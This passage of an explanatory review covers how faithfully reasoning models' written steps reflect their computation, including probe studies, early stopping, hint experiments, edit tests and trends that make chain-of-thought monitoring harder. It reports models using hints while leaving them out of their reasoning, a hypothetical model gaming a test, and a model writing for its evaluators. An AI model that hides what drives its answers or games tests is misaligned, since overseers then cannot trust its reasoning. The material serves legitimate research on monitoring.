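Here ΔP is the slope of the probe's (or forced answer's) accuracy, and ΔG is the slope of the grader's. The gap is large if the probe is right from the beginning while the grader improves slowly, and near zero if the two improve at the same rate.

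| Model and test | Probe against grader | Forced answer against grader |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1 the difference between the tests is very large, and it can't be an artefact of reusing the MMLU probe, because forced answering gives almost the same figures. This is good evidence that on hard questions R1's written steps and its internal leaning towards an answer develop together. The result for GPT-OSS is less clear. Its gap on the hard test is still about half as large as on the easy one, although its responses have fewer steps, which makes the slopes harder to estimate.

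The measure also misses any constant lead, because it compares slopes. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the grader from beginning to end, the measured gap would be zero. R1's eventual choice was also partly predictable from the start of its GPQA-Diamond responses. At that point, at least one of the probe and the forced answer matched the eventual choice on about 60% of questions, compared with about 44% for two independent random guesses.

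Boppana and colleagues use the work of the philosopher Paul Grice to explain why a model would go on writing when its answer is settled. Grice described conversation as cooperative and listed things a cooperative speaker does, such as staying relevant, having evidence for what they say, and being brief and clear. Training on final answers rewards relevance and evidence because they help the model get the answer right, but it doesn't reward being brief or saying early that it is sure. This would account for steps that are usually on topic and seldom plainly false, but far longer than they need to be.

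Some of the extra text may still be useful. A person who is sure of an answer can still really check it, even if the check nearly always confirms it. The probe can't distinguish a check that could have changed the answer from one that couldn't. The results also come from questions with four options, which a model can answer from a vague sense of which option looks right. A proof or a long program can hardly be complete in the activations before the model has written any of it, though the general approach might be.

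### Larger models and shorter responses

How difficult a question is depends on the model answering it. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU measurements on four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Probes predicted the final answer from the start of a response more accurately in larger models. Probe accuracy climbed quickly and then levelled off for R1, stayed flat and rose late for the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and began near chance for the smallest. The text of the smaller models also lagged less far behind their activations, particularly in the first half of a response. In other experiments too, larger models, and models with thinking switched on, more often started with their eventual answer already likely.

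The simplest explanation is that R1 has stored facts that the smaller models have to derive as they generate text. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The researchers got no working probe from most of the 14-billion-parameter model's layers, and they suspect a problem with how the probes were trained. Although R1's text started further behind the activations, it also caught up with them faster.

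If the answer is settled early, a developer could save money by ending the response there. The probes for R1 were well *calibrated*, meaning that answers they gave 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. Boppana and colleagues used this to end responses as soon as confidence passed a threshold, taking the probe's choice as the answer. At a 95% threshold on MMLU, R1 kept 97% of its accuracy and wrote 68% fewer tokens. At an 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond, it also kept 97% of its accuracy and wrote half as many tokens. Savings depend on the threshold, and the paper's headline figures are up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. Training can also remove redundant steps permanently.

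Saving half the tokens on a test that is supposed to require genuine reasoning suggests that, even on hard questions, much of the later text does little to change the choice. But the lost 3% may include the cases in which later steps matter most. One MMLU question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's prediction leaned towards option B, which would have been right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in B reached 90% after R1 had gone through the options. At step 38, R1's reasoning identified the difference between the two versions and corrected the answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. A 90% confidence threshold would have stopped the response on the wrong answer.

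### Does backtracking reflect a change of mind?

Moments like the Python correction make written reasoning look like thought. Boppana and colleagues asked how typical the correction was. They had the grader mark every step in which a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. They then separated out the responses in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These made up 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses. If R1 wrote "wait" only for show, the marked steps should be about as common in these responses as in the rest.

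Backtracking appeared in 2.0% of steps in the confident responses and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. The paper's abstract says these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which is too strong for a roughly twofold difference. Responses were also excluded from the confident group if the probe dipped below 90% at any point, so some of the others may not have shifted much. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect if backtracking usually accompanies real uncertainty, though some steps in the confident responses showed hesitation with no counterpart in the probe's readings.

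The timing is less clear. If an internal change of answer caused the backtracking, the probe's output should shift shortly before the backtracking appears in the text. The researchers counted a change of 20 percentage points between consecutive steps as a shift, and looked at the ten steps around it. In R1's MMLU responses, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, but on GPQA-Diamond they were not. For GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond, they were less common after a shift than elsewhere. In some of the results, the written reconsideration seemed to come first, as it would if the model changed its answer because of what it had just written. Changing the window or the threshold altered the pattern considerably, so the direction of influence remains unknown.

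### A million responses and few insights

A model can really change its mind and still end up with a worse answer. DeepSeek's work on R1 made the "Aha!" moment well known by showing a model interrupting itself with "Wait" and re-evaluating its solution. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied how common and how useful such moments are. They used GRPO to train three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and collected more than a million responses from checkpoints during training. The tasks were mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car.

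A grader model, GPT-4o, marked responses in which the model abandoned one strategy for another. Its labels agreed well with those of human readers. Only 6.31% of responses contained a shift. Pooled across the three tasks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 2.57% of the responses with a shift and 16.44% of those without, but that comparison is misleading. By the paper's own counts, more than four-fifths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether it changed strategy or not. The separate tasks are more informative:

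| Model and task | Responses with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

In mathematics, responses that changed strategy were much less accurate in every model, partly because models change strategy more often on problems they find hard. When the researchers compared responses to the same problem, the accuracy gap for the smallest model shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. The advantage of changing strategy on crosswords also shrank, from over 10 points to about 3, and was no longer distinguishable from chance. Changes in strategy did not become more useful during training.

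D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted a shift in strategy as an "Aha!" moment only if it met three conditions. All earlier checkpoints had to fail on the problem nearly every time, they had to show few shifts on it, and at the current checkpoint the responses with a shift had to be right more often than responses overall. With the tasks pooled, fewer than 2% of samples met all three conditions.

This result mostly doesn't contradict *Reasoning Theater*, in which backtracking appeared to be genuine, because the two studies measured different things. Boppana and colleagues compared the text with the model's internal confidence, without testing whether backtracking led to better answers. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared the text with the correct answer and did not read activations. A model that is truly unsure may well hesitate, change its approach and still get the problem wrong. The hesitation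 would then reflect real uncertainty, and we would expect low accuracy to accompany it.

There is some support for this in how the penalty varies. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and high when it spreads its probability over many. Among the fifth of mathematics responses with the highest average entropy, those with a shift were about 7 points less accurate than the others. Among the rest, they were about 23 points less accurate. Changing course does less harm when the model has reason to be unsure.

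But the same measure also counts against a full reconciliation. If shifts were signs of uncertainty, they should be more common where entropy is high. This was true in crosswords and Rush Hour, but in mathematics shifts were less common where entropy was high. Next-token entropy and a probe's confidence in an answer measure different kinds of uncertainty, since a probe can predict the answer confidently while the model still gives similar probabilities to several ways of phrasing the next sentence. The models also differ greatly in size, and the two studies use different standards for what counts as a change of course. A direct test would run probes on responses labelled for correctness and check whether the internal shifts that accompany backtracking lead towards the right answer or away from it.

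An experiment in the same paper shows that reconsidering can help when the model doesn't choose the moment. The researchers ran the smallest model again on each problem with an added line that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with about 51,000 answers changing from wrong to right and about 24,000 from right to wrong. On crosswords, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. A model's own shifts come disproportionately from attempts that are already going badly, whereas the added line went into every attempt. That difference alone could make spontaneous reconsideration look worse than it is.

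### Steps the model can't do without

If R1 can retrieve the meaning of a historical term from the start, its three passes through the options reveal little about how it chose. In a long calculation that the model can't do internally, the written steps have to carry the intermediate results for the answer to be right. The case for trusting such steps rests on the limit, described by Korbak and colleagues, that a long series of dependent operations has to pass through the text.

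A rough version of the arithmetic shows how the limit works. Suppose a calculation takes D operations, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a single run of the model can perform at most L of them in sequence. The model then needs at least

D / L

runs, rounded up, and between runs it has to pass on its intermediate results in written tokens. With D = 1,000 and L = 100, that is ten runs. A reader who has the text has something from every stage of the calculation, although perhaps not in a form that is easy to understand.

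Forced answering is a good test of whether a model needs its steps, because the model must answer without the rest of them. A step's effect on the predicted answer is a less reliable guide, because a needed step may leave the prediction unchanged when the model was already almost certain to write it, as in Du and colleagues' example of the logical expression.

When a model has to write about a factor to use it, the factor's absence from the steps is stronger evidence that it played no part, and Bayes' rule can quantify the difference. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model's decision depended on an applicant's nationality, but the steps don't mention it. Suppose also that the steps omit nationality in 95% of cases where it played no part. If the model has to write about nationality to use it, the steps might omit it in only 5% of cases where it did play a part. The omission then cuts the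 odds of hidden influence by a factor of 19. If the model can use nationality without writing about it, the steps might omit it in 80% of those cases, and the same omission cuts the odds by a factor of only about 1.2.

This protection covers only the parts of the computation that are too long for the model to do without writing them out. A simple influence, such as that of the patient's sex in the medical cases, needs few operations, even when the rest of the problem is difficult.

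### What models can do without writing

The protection also weakens as models become able to do more without writing. Researchers measure this by finding the hardest problems a model can solve without writing intermediate steps. They often express the difficulty as the time a skilled person would need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best previously tested model could only solve problems that would take about six minutes.

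The 40 minutes a student would take is an estimate of difficulty, and doesn't mean that Astra performed 40 minutes' worth of operations in sequence. A student spends part of that time on slow arithmetic and on trying ideas one after another. A network can do some of this work in parallel, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did on a small scale when it added 36 and 59. A better-trained model may need a smaller D in the arithmetic above, because it recognises a result that it would otherwise have to derive.

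The network's design can also raise L. A *looped transformer* passes each token through some of its layers several times, so it can do more operations in sequence before it has to write anything. If looping quadrupled L to 400, the calculation with 1,000 operations would need three runs instead of ten. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. Its architecture may therefore explain part of its lead, but the test result alone can't show how much.

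OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examined which parts of a model's development contribute to the problem. It tracked the model's ability to solve problems without written steps and its *controllability*, which is how well it can deliberately shape its written reasoning, for instance by leaving something out.

The first quantity improved with some changes of architecture and with lower *perplexity* in the base model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

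perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

The sum runs over the T tokens of a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is the main goal of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text, so a developer can't easily give it up. draganover gathered evidence for the same relationship and called on all the leading companies to publish their figures. The evidence is a correlation, and models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have seen more data. Which of the three is responsible may not matter much to someone who has to monitor the next model.

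Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote could both raise controllability. OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that controllability fell with more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Both findings can be true, because reinforcement learning may raise controllability in some cases and not others. But this means further training can't be relied on to keep models from controlling what they write.

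OpenAI warns that both quantities are imperfect proxies for monitorability. They measure a model's abilities, but the harm depends on how it behaves. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning accurately. R1's answer to an easy history question may be settled from the start, but its description of the options can still be accurate. A model that can leave something out when told to may never do so otherwise. OpenAI still concludes that the two measures together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

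The UK AI Security Institute's own pre-release tests support the same conclusion. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Developers have some control over this. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor, and a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one while being easier to monitor. This is consistent with *Reasoning Theater*, where smaller models' text matched their activations more closely than larger models' text did on the same questions. However, longer reasoning uses more tokens to reach the same answer, which early stopping is meant to avoid.

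## What a reader can and cannot learn from the steps

People read reasoning steps to check the argument or to learn about the model. Checking whether each step follows, the facts are true and the conclusion is right takes only the text and some knowledge of the subject. Learning how the model reached its answer, what influenced it and how it is likely to handle the next problem also requires some connection between the text and the computation behind it. A reader can therefore check every line and still know little about the model.

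### A checked proof and an unseen search

A mathematical proof from September 2026 shows how much the two can differ. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down under them. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's system proved that it can. In the proof, a fluid starting at rest under a smooth outside force develops unbounded speeds in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

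The proof has a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, but they can do this without knowing anything about who or what wrote the proof.

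This is about as strong as checking gets, but it reveals almost nothing about the search. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents running at once, which exchanged 2.7 million messages. What the public knows about how they worked comes from OpenAI's account:

- OpenAI set some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others to prove that they can break down.
- Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them this solution.
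- OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others.
- When a further-trained version of the model became available partway through, the agents switched to it.

A reader couldn't work out any of this from the proof, because the Lean file could have been identical if a single agent had found the whole argument in an hour.

An unreleased model found the argument, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to put it into Lean and verify it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes a training method that divides the work in a similar way. Training a model to write solutions that weaker systems can check tends to make it less accurate, which is the "legibility tax" of the title. The method avoids this by training one model to solve problems and a separate "translator" to rewrite the solutions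 in a checkable form. The translation may be ideal for checking, but its wording is poor evidence about how the solver worked, because the solver didn't write it.

The proof can't settle the dispute over credit either, because Lean would accept it wherever its ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into Codex. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

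### Steps as help for a weaker reader

Most reasoning has no formal version, so a person or another model has to read it. The other model is often smaller and cheaper than the one it is checking. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* examines whether strong models' steps are any use to such a reader. The researchers collected about 84,000 sets of reasoning steps from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave a small model the first part of each text, let it continue to an answer, and repeated this with longer and longer parts. The resulting score, called transfer utility, is

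TU = average over x of P(small model is correct | first x% of the steps)

Steps score well if they help early, rather than only when the answer is almost written out. The two small models had 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, solving 81% of problems, but its steps ranked 11th for transfer utility. The steps were concise and the least repetitive of any model's, but they presumably left out things that a weaker reader needed. In the terms used by Emmons and colleagues, that omission is closer to a lack of coverage than a lack of legibility.

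The results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests, which presents low transfer as typical of the highest-performing models. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, joint third for accuracy, ranked first and third for transfer. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer was only −0.39. Transfer correlated more strongly with length (+0.68), and the steps of Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 were long, repetitive and full of backtracking. A weaker reader may depend on material that an editor would cut, which is a reason for caution about training that rewards short, tidy steps.

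The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers left out every excerpt that contained the answer, with an average correlation of 0.84 between the two versions. This suggests that the small models were not simply copying the answer once it appeared in the text.

Small models also judged whether complete solutions were right. On mathematics, they judged more accurately when the solution came from a model with high transfer utility. The F1 score used to measure this runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged errors that were real. For R1's solutions, F1 was 0.90 on planted errors and 0.85 on R1's own mistakes. For GPT-OSS-120B's solutions, it fell from 0.83 to 0.47. The models' own mistakes came from problems that most of the 12 models had failed, so the difficulty of those problems probably explains part of this drop.

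On the science questions, transfer utility predicted nothing after the researchers controlled for length. A small model can redo a line of algebra, but it can't confirm a chemistry fact it never learned. These results are also all correlations, so they don't prove that raising a model's transfer utility would make its mistakes easier to catch.

Transfer utility measures how useful a text is for checking and continuing an argument, regardless of who wrote it. A textbook solution would also help the small models, and might score higher than anything the strong models wrote.

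### The formats people like and the ones they check well

Readers don't always prefer the format of a model's reasoning that helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They kept 27 problems on which every format led to the right answer, and planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited through university classes, then looked for errors, rated the formats and chose a favourite.

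| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located | Ease of understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Majority vote of five solutions | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
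| General template, filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

The formats with a plan or a series of smaller problems together got 48% of the votes, but plain steps did best on every other measure in the table. Participants most often picked the series of smaller problems as the format that made errors easiest to locate. They located nearly all the errors in it, but they also reported errors in about a fifth of the correct versions.

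Some of these differences may be due to chance. Only two more people chose the plan format as their favourite than chose plain steps. In the error-finding task, each participant saw each format only once, so a format's false-alarm and location rates are together based on at most 50 judgements. Two false alarms in 26 judgements and five in 24 would produce the 7.7% and 20.8% in the table. Participants located 95.5% of errors in plain steps and 57.1% in the plan format. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, though it may partly reflect where the errors happened to be.

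*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) reports a smaller study in which format made little difference. Eighteen graduate students answered questions about reasoning that four language models had produced together, such as where conflicting attempts had diverged. They were right 82% of the time with a graph, 82% with a summary of votes and 79% with a debate. The questions tested whether the students understood the reasoning, so a format that did equally well here could still be worse for finding mistakes.

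Lim and colleagues also asked people to choose the step that led most directly to the answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats. Even readers who were good at finding a mistake in plain steps agreed little on this choice, although the solutions averaged only about four steps.

### Judging which steps mattered

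Perhaps those readers disagreed because the text didn't contain the answer to the question. Du and colleagues tested this with language models as the readers. They compared the models' judgements with each step's measured advantage, which is how much the step changed the probability of the model's eventual answer. They estimated that probability from 50 restarts at each point. In the geometry problem, for instance, the useful self-check had an advantage of 0.42, and the similar-sounding one had none.

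Fifty restarts give a noisy estimate. If the true probability is 50% both before and after a step, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.1

which is as large as the effect that Du and colleagues wanted to detect. They therefore pooled neighbouring points between which the probability stayed level. With 25 points on each side of a step, there are 1,250 restarts per side and the standard error falls to 0.02. They called a step consequential only if the change was at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 and they could pin it to that one step.

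Such steps made up only about 2% of the steps in mathematics responses from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode switched off. The researchers asked several language models to find them from the text alone. They also trained specialised *critics* on the results of the restarts and tested them on new responses. Without special training, the best language model scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the estimates. The critics did much better, but mainly on responses with wrong answers. The next table shows how many of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% for importance were consequential.

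| Responses | Critics, same benchmarks as in training | Critics, new benchmark | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 55–60% | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Right final answer | 8–16% | 18–29% | 72% and 56% respectively |

The ceiling allows for noise in the measurements, and it is a cautious estimate, so a critic can exceed it.

Du and colleagues suggest three reasons for the contrast. When a small model gets a problem wrong, it often seems to invent an answer at the end, so a critic can score well by flagging the line that states it. Mistakes are also easier to notice than good ideas. And in correct responses, the text may contain little usable information about which steps mattered.

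There is good reason to expect this last possibility, because a step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the reader can't see. Suppose a solution includes the line "let x be the shorter side". The line has no advantage if the model finds this idea in every attempt, but it is what solved the problem if the model finds the idea once in ten attempts and usually fails without it. A reader can't tell these cases apart without knowing what the model usually writes. With an error, the reader can at least see that something went wrong at that point. The same difficulty applies to process reward models, which score steps from their text, if developers want the scores to show which steps produced the answer.

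### Answers that were likely from the start

Du and colleagues also tracked how the probability of a correct answer changed during each response. In some responses, more than half of the restarts led to the correct answer from the first step onwards. With thinking mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses like this rose from 24% to 61%. With thinking mode off, the share rose from 25% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 39% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Almost all of this increase came from problems on which a correct answer had never been likely. Performance therefore improved mostly because more responses were likely to succeed from the start, and much less because more responses recovered partway through.

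The method used by Du and colleagues can't show that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins, as they claim, because each restart lets the model write a complete solution. A model that needs 200 lines of working but nearly always gets them right would have a high probability of success at the first line, even though it had not yet worked out the answer. Forced answering and probes, as in *Reasoning Theater*, are better tests of whether the model already has the answer. High early values show that the outcome was predictable, which is enough to explain why few steps in these responses count as consequential.

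Wrong answers, by contrast, usually became likely during the response, either through one step or little by little. The models were committed to their wrong answer from the start in only 1–3% of incorrect responses with thinking mode off, and in 12.4% with it on. This is encouraging for someone checking an argument, because the place where a solution went wrong is often in the text.

### Opposite answers, similar reasoning

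If a model's steps explain its decision, different decisions should come with different steps. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examines what models write when a document contradicts something they learned in training. The study tested six models on 200 factual questions, each paired with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer. Two of the models answered both with and without extended thinking.

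The comparison used questions about obscure subjects and two kinds of prompt. In one, the document came after the model's own answer in the conversation. In the other, the prompt included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model accepted the document's answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

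Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", and used another model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts with lists u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Pairs of texts with opposite conclusions had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same conclusion and 0.140 for texts about unrelated questions. In one example, a document described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same facts about a comet, astronomy and guitar teaching under both prompts, then accepted the description under one and rejected it under the other.

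Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of what a model writes in these cases is a display of knowledge, and that monitors should pay attention to its expressions of confidence instead of its argument. But the arguments may be more informative than this suggests. This kind of similarity score largely reflects what a text is about, so two lawyers arguing opposite sides of a case would also score highly. The comparison also excluded the phrases in which a model might have said whether it was relying on the document or on its own memory. Even in the Seki example, the response that accepted the document gave the reason that there might be another person of the same name.

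The samples are also small. The 71 pairs include only 3 from DeepSeek R1 and 6 from Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer, and that result comes from 12 pairs. Jeripity Venkata read five of these. In those five, GPT-4o cited specific facts when its earlier answer was in the conversation, and expressed uncertainty when the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge.

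The evidence for confidence ratings is also weak. On obscure subjects, a model's 1-to-5 confidence ratings tended to be higher when it had already learned the fact, but this accounted for only about 2% of the variation. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the relationship between confidence and the decision reversed from one prompt to the other.

There is better evidence that it matters which text people read. Three of the models produced both internal thinking and an explanation for the user. When these models reached opposite answers, their thinking differed more than their explanations did (average similarity was 0.709 for the thinking and 0.787 for the explanations). Most of this difference came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone who read only its explanations would have missed some of what changed.

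### Hints that models didn't mention

The best-known evidence against trusting written steps comes from experiments with hints. Turpin and colleagues (2023) put cues in prompts that pushed models towards particular answers, and found that the models' explanations left out the cues. In April 2025, Anthropic applied the method to two reasoning models. Some prompts mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and others included the answer in what looked like metadata. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's steps mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most settings their steps mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

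Anthropic warned that the multiple-choice questions may have been too easy for the models to need written reasoning. Du and colleagues cite work in which models' steps tended to be more faithful on tasks where the models needed them, although the medical cases in which the patient's sex went unmentioned show that this doesn't always hold. The rate at which models acknowledge hints also depends on where researchers look. Jeripity Venkata reports that Yüksel and colleagues (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which acknowledged hints 87.5% of the time in their internal thinking but only 28.6% of the time in their stated output. The models and hints differed from Anthropic's, so the higher figure doesn't prove that models have become more open.

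These tests may also give too much weight to whether a model mentions a hint. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 anecdotes in which most people would judge the author to be in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting the opposite. The model gave the verdict the cue suggested 95% of the time with the cue and 37% without it. The share of responses with at least one consequential step was 58% without the cue and 15% with it. The cue usually made the verdict predictable before the model wrote anything. A hint test would count a response that mentioned the cue as faithful, and the mention would be accurate, but writing it would seldom have changed the verdict.

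### What reading does establish

A reader can find errors in an argument without knowing what the model was doing internally. In the knowledge-conflict study, a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and Llama 4 Maverick supported this by inventing a village called The Hague in Nebraska. A reader can check a map to see that this is false. But finding an error doesn't prove that it led to the answer. The trained noughts-and-crosses model miscounted the pieces on the board and still chose a best move.

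Reading the steps can also reveal intentions that a model states. If a model writes that it will make a test pass without fixing the program, a developer has good reason to check what it did next. Silence is much weaker evidence when a model can use something without writing about it. Suppose, based on Anthropic's figures, that a model mentions a hint 25% of the time when it uses one, and never otherwise. A mention then shows that the model used the hint, but if the chance that it did was 50% beforehand, silence lowers that chance only to about 43%. A stated intention is also weaker evidence if the model is writing for an audience, as Gemini 4 Argon did when it greeted the evaluators reading its reasoning.

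Finally, reading the steps can help researchers choose which ones to test. Restarting a model 50 times at every step of 1,000 responses, each 100 steps long, would take five million continuations. If a critic first picked out the most suspicious 0.5% of steps, restarting the model 50 times before and 50 times after each of them would take about 50,000. Judging by the results on Qwen3-1.7B, more than half of the selected steps would probably matter if the responses had wrong answers. If the answers were right, most of the selected steps would probably have made no difference, and the researchers would have to test many more to find the ones that did.

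## Tests that go beyond reading the steps

Researchers can restart a model from different points in its reasoning to measure how much each step changed the likely answer, without altering the text the model wrote. They can also damage the text, use the original text to predict how the model will answer a new question, or compare it with the model's activations. These tests support different claims, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

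### Damaging the steps

In an editing test, researchers change part of a model's reasoning and let the model carry on from there. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine models had solved, and edited each solution at five points.

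Two of the seven edits preserved the meaning: a correct next step written by another model, and a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of reasoning about an unrelated topic. The model then continued eight times from each edited text, and counted as having recovered if at least five of the eight answers were right.

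Most models nearly always recovered. With edits 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B recovered in 99.3% of cases, an 8-billion-parameter model in 94.0%, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 65.3%. Recovery depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which had started it. QwQ recovered in 97.1% of cases when it continued the smallest model's damaged reasoning, while the smallest model recovered in 67.1% when it continued QwQ's.

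A model may have relied on a written step even if changing that step doesn't change its answer. Suppose a model is working out 36 × 47. It has written 36 × 40 = 1,440 and 36 × 7 = 252, and a researcher changes 252 to 262. If the model answers 1,702, it used the altered line. If it answers 1,692, it may have ignored the line, or it may have noticed the mistake and recalculated the number because it needed it.

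The length of the continuations suggests that models often did extra work. A wrong step made the reasoning 9–32% longer in eight of the nine models, and the Wikipedia paragraph made it at least 53% longer in all of them. Every model could also solve the problems from the beginning, so a model that lost its place could start again. If a model had to answer immediately after the edit, it couldn't redo the work in writing, though it might still redo some of it internally.

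A changed answer is easier to interpret because it shows that the text affected the result, but it doesn't show that the text describes the computation. The Catalan program that stores every number with ten added would also give a wrong answer if someone altered its list.

Of the edits, paraphrasing did the most damage overall, although it kept the content. About 15% of sentences in the unedited reasoning expressed doubt, such as "let me check", compared with about 7% in the paraphrased text. The models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in about 8% of their next 20 sentences. Seven of the nine models also wrote 22% to 62% less. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt help models recover from errors.

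That is plausible, but the paraphrase changed more than the doubt. A different model rewrote everything up to that point, whereas the other edits changed or added only one step. On logic problems, the researchers also tried adding the word "Wait" after each early edit. Recovery rose by 20.5 percentage points after the unrelated opening but by only 3.0 after the paraphrase. Adding one doubtful word doesn't restore a cautious style, so the cause remains unclear. The result still suggests that tidying a model's reasoning halfway through a problem may be risky.

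Editing tests could also mislead if a model notices the edit and behaves differently because it suspects a test. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2, could notice such edits. They altered half of the reasoning texts and asked the models which ones had changed. Without a warning that someone might have edited the text, the models did no better than chance. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, and on two of the three tests most results were indistinguishable from chance even when the second half of the reasoning was missing.

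The models were also about as good at detecting edits to another model's reasoning as to their own. When told that one step had changed and asked which, they found a paraphrased or deleted step less than 10% of the time on general-knowledge questions. They found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5–89.5% of the time, depending on the model.

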